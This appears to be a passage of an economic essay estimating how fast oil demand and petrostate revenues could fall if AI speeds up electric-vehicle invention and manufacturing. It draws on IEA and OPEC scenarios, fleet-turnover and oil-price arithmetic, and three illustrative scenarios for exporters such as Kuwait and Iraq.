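Iran's experience suggests that a government with ten years to adjust can replace much of its lost oil income with taxes. Whether petrostates would get ten years depends partly on how long the world keeps buying oil. The best-known projections are in the IEA's World Energy Outlook, whose 2026 edition came out in November, almost nine months after the war with Iran began.

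### Oil demand without an AI surge

None of the outlook's scenarios is a forecast, according to *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (IEA, 2025). They differ mainly in what governments do. Evans (2026) defines the main ones in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in force, while the Stated Policies Scenario adds firm plans that governments have not yet put into effect. A third scenario starts from a climate target and works backwards, so it is a poor guide to what governments are likely to do. The 2026 edition adds an Additional Response Case, in which governments react to the Hormuz crisis by electrifying faster and saving more energy.

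The table compares these paths with OPEC's forecast. The Current Policies figures are from the 2025 edition, as reported in Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). The other two IEA paths are from The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, and OPEC's forecast is from S&P Global's *OPEC hikes 2050 oil demand forecast again* (2026).

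| Path | Demand in 2035, million barrels a day | Demand in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, Current Policies (before the war) | 105 | 113 |
| IEA, Stated Policies | just over 101 | – |
| IEA, Additional Response | 97 | 85 |
| OPEC | – | 124 |

The IEA's paths start from 100 million barrels a day in 2024. OPEC starts from 105 million in 2025, partly because it counts biofuels.

Evans reports that the Hormuz shock changed the IEA's main scenarios very little. Blum (2026) writes in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil* that the agency still expects oil demand to peak by 2030. Even in the Additional Response Case, the world uses only 3 percent less oil in 2035 than it did in 2024. After that, demand falls by about 0.9 percent a year.

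In that case, electric vehicles displace more than 11 million barrels of oil a day. This is about twice the 5.4 million that the IEA projected for 2030 before the war, in *Amid rising geopolitical strains, oil markets face new uncertainties*. Total demand still hardly falls, because other uses of oil are growing. The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years* (2025) names aviation, trucking and petrochemicals as the main sources of growth under current policies.

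Consumers cut their use of oil much faster than this in 2026. In May they used 5.8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. But this was mostly a response to high prices and shortages. In August the IEA expected demand to fall by 1.6 million barrels a day over the year and grow by 2.4 million in 2027, according to Gulf News' *Global oil demand expected to decline by 1.6 mb/d in 2026*. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the crisis to bring forward the long-term decline. In Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*, she says the disruption was frightening enough to change both policy and consumer behaviour.

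Some Gulf exporters could lose sales even if world demand held up. *There is no going back 'to the way it was before'* (Delgado and Arasu, 2026) reports an IEA projection that, if shipping through Hormuz stays risky, the flow of oil through the strait could fall from 20 million barrels a day before the war to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million by 2035. Much of the oil no longer shipped through the strait would presumably leave by pipeline, although Kuwait would first have to pay for one.

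Government revenue can fall much further than demand. *Beyond Petrostates* (2021), by the London think tank Carbon Tracker, compared a low-carbon future with the oil industry's expectations. It estimated that 40 oil-dependent states would collect about $9 trillion less over two decades, roughly half of their expected oil and gas revenue. That averages about $11 billion a year for each state. Carbon Tracker's *PetroStates of Decline* (2023) put the shortfall at $8 trillion by 2040 if the world moved away from oil at a moderate pace. Both estimates measure losses against the sales the industry expected, so they overstate how far revenue would fall from its present level. The losses still matter for any government that has borrowed or made promises based on those expectations.

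### From an invention to an empty treasury

None of these paths assumes that AI suddenly speeds up invention. If it did, five things would still have to happen before a petrostate ran out of money:

1. Researchers invent something better or cheaper than oil.
2. Companies build the factories to make it and the mines to supply them.
3. Owners replace the cars, lorries and boilers that burn oil.
4. The oil price falls because buyers need less.
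5. The government uses up its savings and credit.

For Chilean nitrate and Amazon rubber, 13 to 18 years passed between the rival product's first commercial use and the crisis. The steps can overlap, however, and the first step is largely complete for cars. Drivers bought 17 million electric cars in 2024, and the IEA expected them to buy more than 20 million in 2025, about a quarter of all new cars. The agency now considers electricity cost-competitive across large parts of transport, heating and industry. New inventions would matter more for planes, ships and plastics, which account for much of the expected growth in oil use.

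Replacing existing vehicles is slow because they last a long time. If owners scrap 6 percent of vehicles each year, the share of the old fleet still on the road after t years is

old vehicles left = (1 − 0.06)^t

Even if every new vehicle were electric from tomorrow, about 51 percent of the present fleet (0.94^11) would still be burning oil after 11 years. The table shows the result under other assumptions, for a fleet that stays the same size and starts with no electric vehicles.

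| New vehicles that are electric | Vehicles scrapped each year | Fleet still burning oil after 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6% | 80% |
| 50% | 6% | 75% |
| 100% | 6% | 51% |
| 100% | 12% | 25% |

The IEA's 2025 outlook projected that the electric share of sales would level off at about 40 percent by 2035 under current policies. Under stated policies, it would rise above 50 percent by then, according to BusinessDay. The first two rows are therefore close to the IEA's projections for the mid-2030s, and the third is far more ambitious.

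Road vehicles use about 45 percent of the world's oil. Replacing half of them over 11 years would cut total demand by about 22 percent, or 2.3 percent a year, if other uses stayed the same. The fall could be somewhat faster because people drive new vehicles more than old ones. But rich countries export many used cars to poorer ones, where they stay on the road for years.

### Which steps AI could shorten

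The best recent evidence on AI-assisted research comes from AI development. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

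*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that when OpenAI's researchers gave AI agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

Invention is harder to automate. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one model achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them. So in late 2026, AI was speeding up research mainly by doing well-defined work faster, although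 its abilities were improving within months.

Battery research differs from AI research because someone has to make the battery and test it. At two hours per cycle, charging and discharging a cell 1,000 times takes about 83 days. Suppose a new battery needs six years of design and analysis and four years of physical tests. If AI does the design and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 years instead of ten. Even if design and analysis took no time, the tests would still take four years. AI could shorten the tests too, by predicting which designs will fail or by running many robotic laboratories at once, but it will always take some time to show that a battery can last 15 years.

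AI would shorten the second step, building factories, only if it could also speed up physical work. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the case that it could in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. They describe three stages:

- AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, so that the whole stock doubles about once a year.
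- Microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks, a stage that Davidson and Hadshar call very speculative.

The second stage would already be fast enough to change the outlook for oil. If robot factories began with 1 percent of the world's current vehicle output and doubled production every year, they would match that output in under seven years. Three years later they could make more than 700 million vehicles a year, enough to replace the world's 1.5 billion vehicles in about two years. An oil exporter would see very little change for the first five years, except perhaps extra sales during the boom, and then an abrupt change.

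Cheap manufacturing could also give owners a reason to scrap vehicles that still work. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year might save about $700 a year by switching from petrol to electricity. A new electric car costing $30,000 would take more than 40 years to pay for itself, so few people would scrap a working petrol car to buy one. If robots cut the price to $5,000, the electric car would pay for itself in about seven years.

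Self-driving electric taxis are the clearest way in which AI could cut oil use faster than the scrapping rate suggests, because they could displace oil even if no one scraps a car. A taxi that covers 75,000 kilometres a year drives as far as five private cars. A hundred million of them, little more than one year of world vehicle production, could do as much driving as a third of the present fleet. They would replace fewer cars than that, because most people travel at the same times of day and many live where taxis are scarce.

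### Permits, minerals and capital

The case against a rapid change is that most delays in building things have little to do with a shortage of ideas or workers. An AI system can write a permit application in minutes, but local residents can still object and courts still have to hear their case. The Jerusalem Post's account of the outlook mentions inadequate power grids and charging networks as obstacles. Governments can also weaken their climate policies. AGSI reports that the European Union weakened some of its climate targets before the United Nations talks in 2025. However, permits would delay China less than Europe or the United States, and China already makes most of the world's electric car batteries.

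Minerals could be a tighter limit. Making 90 million electric vehicles a year, each with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery, would require about 540,000 tonnes of lithium annually, more than twice what the world's mines produced in 2024. The IEA estimated in 2021 that a new mine takes more than 16 years on average from discovery to first production. Companies can expand existing mines faster than that, and many known deposits have not yet been developed. Sodium-based batteries need no lithium, so better battery chemistry could remove part of the mineral problem.

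Davidson and Hadshar's robots would also require investment before they could build anything. During an AI boom, data centres, robot makers and electricity companies would all be borrowing at once, which could push up interest rates. If the rate on an eight-year, $30,000 car loan rose from 5 to 10 percent, the yearly payment would rise from about $4,640 to $5,620. Higher rates hurt sales of electric cars more than sales of petrol cars, because electric car buyers pay more upfront and save on fuel later.

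These obstacles probably rule out a collapse in oil demand within two or three years. They are less likely to prevent one over ten or fifteen years, especially if AI makes whole economies richer and governments decide to move away from oil. A petrostate could also lose income before demand collapses, because the price of oil can fall long before most of the old vehicles have gone.

### Why income can fall before demand does

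The oil price is very sensitive to small surpluses. Drivers do not drive much more in the month after petrol gets cheaper, and companies do not shut wells that still cover their running costs. Suppose that a 10 percent price cut raises demand and lowers supply by a combined 1 percent in the short run, a combined response of 0.1. The price fall needed to clear a surplus is then

price fall = surplus ÷ combined response = 2% ÷ 0.1 = 20%

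A 20 percent fall in the oil price takes it from $70 a barrel to $56. If an exporter's costs are $20 a barrel, its rent drops from $50 to $36, a loss of 28 percent. If its costs are $50, its rent drops from $20 to $6, a loss of 70 percent.

Past experience suggests that 0.1 is not unreasonably low. In the second half of 2014, the world produced perhaps 1 or 2 percent more oil than it used, and the price fell by more than half, partly because OPEC's decision not to cut output changed what traders expected.

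A change in new car sales alone could create a 2 percent surplus of oil. About a quarter of new cars are already electric. If all new vehicles were electric, the yearly loss of oil demand would grow by about 2 percent of the world total (0.75 × the 6% of the fleet replaced each year × the 45% of oil that road vehicles use). By this arithmetic, an exporter with costs of $20 a barrel could lose more than a quarter of its rent in the first year, while 94 percent of the old fleet was still on the road.

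This calculation assumes that producers do not expect the change. The IEA estimated in 2025 that output from existing oil fields falls by about 8 percent a year if companies stop investing in them, so producers could adjust to a 2 percent fall in demand just by drilling less. Drivers and producers also respond more over time. If their combined response reached 0.5 after a few years, the same surplus would lower the price by only 4 percent. A lasting price collapse therefore requires either that demand fall faster than producers expect for several years in a row or that large producers refuse to cut output.

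Judging by their public statements, producers could easily be surprised by a fall in demand. OPEC sees no peak in demand "on the horizon" and wants the industry to invest $17.7 trillion, S&P Global reports. OPEC's demand forecast for 2050 is almost 40 million barrels a day above the IEA's Additional Response Case. If companies invested for OPEC's forecast and demand followed the IEA's case, they would notice long before 2050, but one or two years of overbuilding would be enough to create a surplus of several percent.

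The oil price can collapse even while demand is growing. In June 2026, when a deal between Iran and the United States seemed close to reopening Hormuz, the IEA forecast that supply would grow by 8 million barrels a day in 2027 and demand by only 2 million. That would leave a surplus of more than 5 million barrels a day, according to investingLive (2026). By the simple formula, a surplus of about 5 percent would halve the price. In practice governments would buy much of the surplus to refill their emergency stocks, since the American reserve is at a 44-year low. But the truce soon collapsed, so it is still unknown how far the price would fall.

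### The race to sell and the withdrawal of lenders

An owner who expects oil to lose its value has reason to sell it sooner. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the "green paradox", because a climate policy that threatens future oil sales can increase sales today. Suppose an owner can earn a rent of $50 on a barrel now or $80 in ten years. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the later sale is worth about $49 today, so waiting costs almost nothing. If the owner comes to expect only $20 in ten years, the later sale is worth about $12 today, and the owner has reason to pump as much as possible now.

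A small exporter gains from pumping more as long as the others do not follow. For example, an exporter that sells 2 million barrels a day at a rent of $50 each earns $100 million a day. If it raises sales by a fifth, to 2.4 million, in a world that uses 104 million barrels a day, the price falls by about 4 percent and its income rises to $114 million. If five such exporters do this, the price falls by 19 percent and each earns only $88 million. All five would be better off if none had increased its output, but none can trust the others to hold back. OPEC exists largely to solve this problem, and its members find it easier to cooperate when they expect many more years of selling oil together.

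Exporters can race to sell their oil only as fast as they can pump it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates normally keep some wells idle and could use them within months. Most other exporters would have to drill new wells to pump more, and an investment that takes ten years to pay back makes little sense if the market will be gone by then.

Private oil companies might respond to an expected decline in demand by investing less in drilling. If they cut back while drivers still needed the oil, supply would fall short and the price would rise. Petrostates could then have several very profitable years just before their income disappeared, and inexperienced finance ministers might take those years as proof that the predictions were wrong. The price would fall first, however, if extra pumping from existing wells raised supply faster than the decline in new wells reduced it. This is the more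 likely order, because producers can probably increase pumping faster than fields run down.

Lenders can cause a crisis before oil income falls. A government whose debts equal 60 percent of GDP and fall due evenly over six years has to refinance 10 percent of GDP every year. If lenders raise the interest rate from 5 to 10 percent, the government pays an extra 0.5 percent of GDP in the first year. But if they refuse to lend, it has to find the whole 10 percent elsewhere that year.

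Lenders have shown little sign so far of expecting such a decline. In 2020, during a deep oil slump, investors bought a 50-year bond from Abu Dhabi. They may have been relying more on the emirate's huge wealth funds than on its oil, so the sale is weak evidence of how they would treat Iraq or Nigeria. Lenders are likely to change their minds together, because each one's chance of repayment depends on the others continuing to lend. A convincing demonstration of a cheap aircraft fuel or a very cheap battery might be enough to change their minds, years before any factory made either in quantity.

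### Three illustrative scenarios

The three scenarios below combine these steps. They are illustrations, not forecasts, and their oil prices are assumptions. Each scenario starts with oil at $70 a barrel, and exporters keep selling the same number of barrels as long as the price covers their costs.

| | Slow | Fast | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vehicles | Electric share grows as in the Additional Response Case | All electric after year 3 | All electric after year 3 |
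| Vehicles scrapped each year | 6% | 6% | 20% after year 3 |
| Other uses of oil | As in the Additional Response Case | Unchanged | Fall by 10% a year after year 3 |
| Change in oil demand after 5 and 10 years | −1%, −3% | −5%, −16% | −27%, −64% |
| Oil price after 5 and 10 years | $65, $60 | $55, $45 | $35, $25 |
| Rent lost by an exporter with costs of $20 | 10%, 20% | 30%, 50% | 70%, 90% |
| Rent lost by an exporter with costs of $50 | 25%, 50% | 75%, all | All, all |

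The slow scenario could happen without AI. It would be uncomfortable for the low-cost exporter and serious for the high-cost one, which would have ten years to replace half of its oil rent.

The fast scenario is very demanding because manufacturers would have to raise annual production of electric vehicles from about 20 million to about 90 million in three years, and the supply of lithium, chargers and power lines would have to keep up. It would be more plausible if it began in the early 2030s, when electric vehicles should make up a larger share of sales. Starting later would delay the losses in oil income without changing their size.

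In the extreme scenario, owners scrap about 300 million vehicles a year, more than three times what the world now produces. That would take something like Davidson and Hadshar's robot factories, or a very large number of self-driving taxis. The scenario also assumes that companies can cheaply mass-produce substitutes for jet fuel and for the oil in plastics. It depends on many developments, and the evidence from late 2026 does not show that robots can yet build factories on their own.

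How long a government could maintain its spending depends on its savings. An exporter might have costs of $20 a barrel, balance its budget at $70 a barrel and get 90 percent of its revenue from oil. To keep spending unchanged for ten years, it would need savings worth one year of spending in the slow scenario and 2.3 years in the fast one. In the extreme scenario, savings worth 2.3 years of spending would be gone by the end of year 7. These estimates assume that prices move in a straight line between the points in the table and stay at $70 until year 3 in the fast and extreme scenarios.

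Kuwait's whole fund equals about 13 years of government spending, so it would outlast the decade even in the extreme scenario if it kept its value and the government could sell its assets. Iraq's headline reserves equal about 13 months of spending. On the same assumptions, they would run out in year 8 of the fast scenario and year 6 of the extreme one. In practice they would run out sooner, because Iraq's break-even oil price is well above $70, so it would start with a deficit.

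These dates also assume that lenders and rival exporters react only after demand falls. In the fast and extreme scenarios, oil income is intact until year 3, but companies would have to start building the factories a year or two earlier, and investors in petrostate bonds would see the construction. A government that had to refinance large debts could therefore run short of money before it lost any customers.
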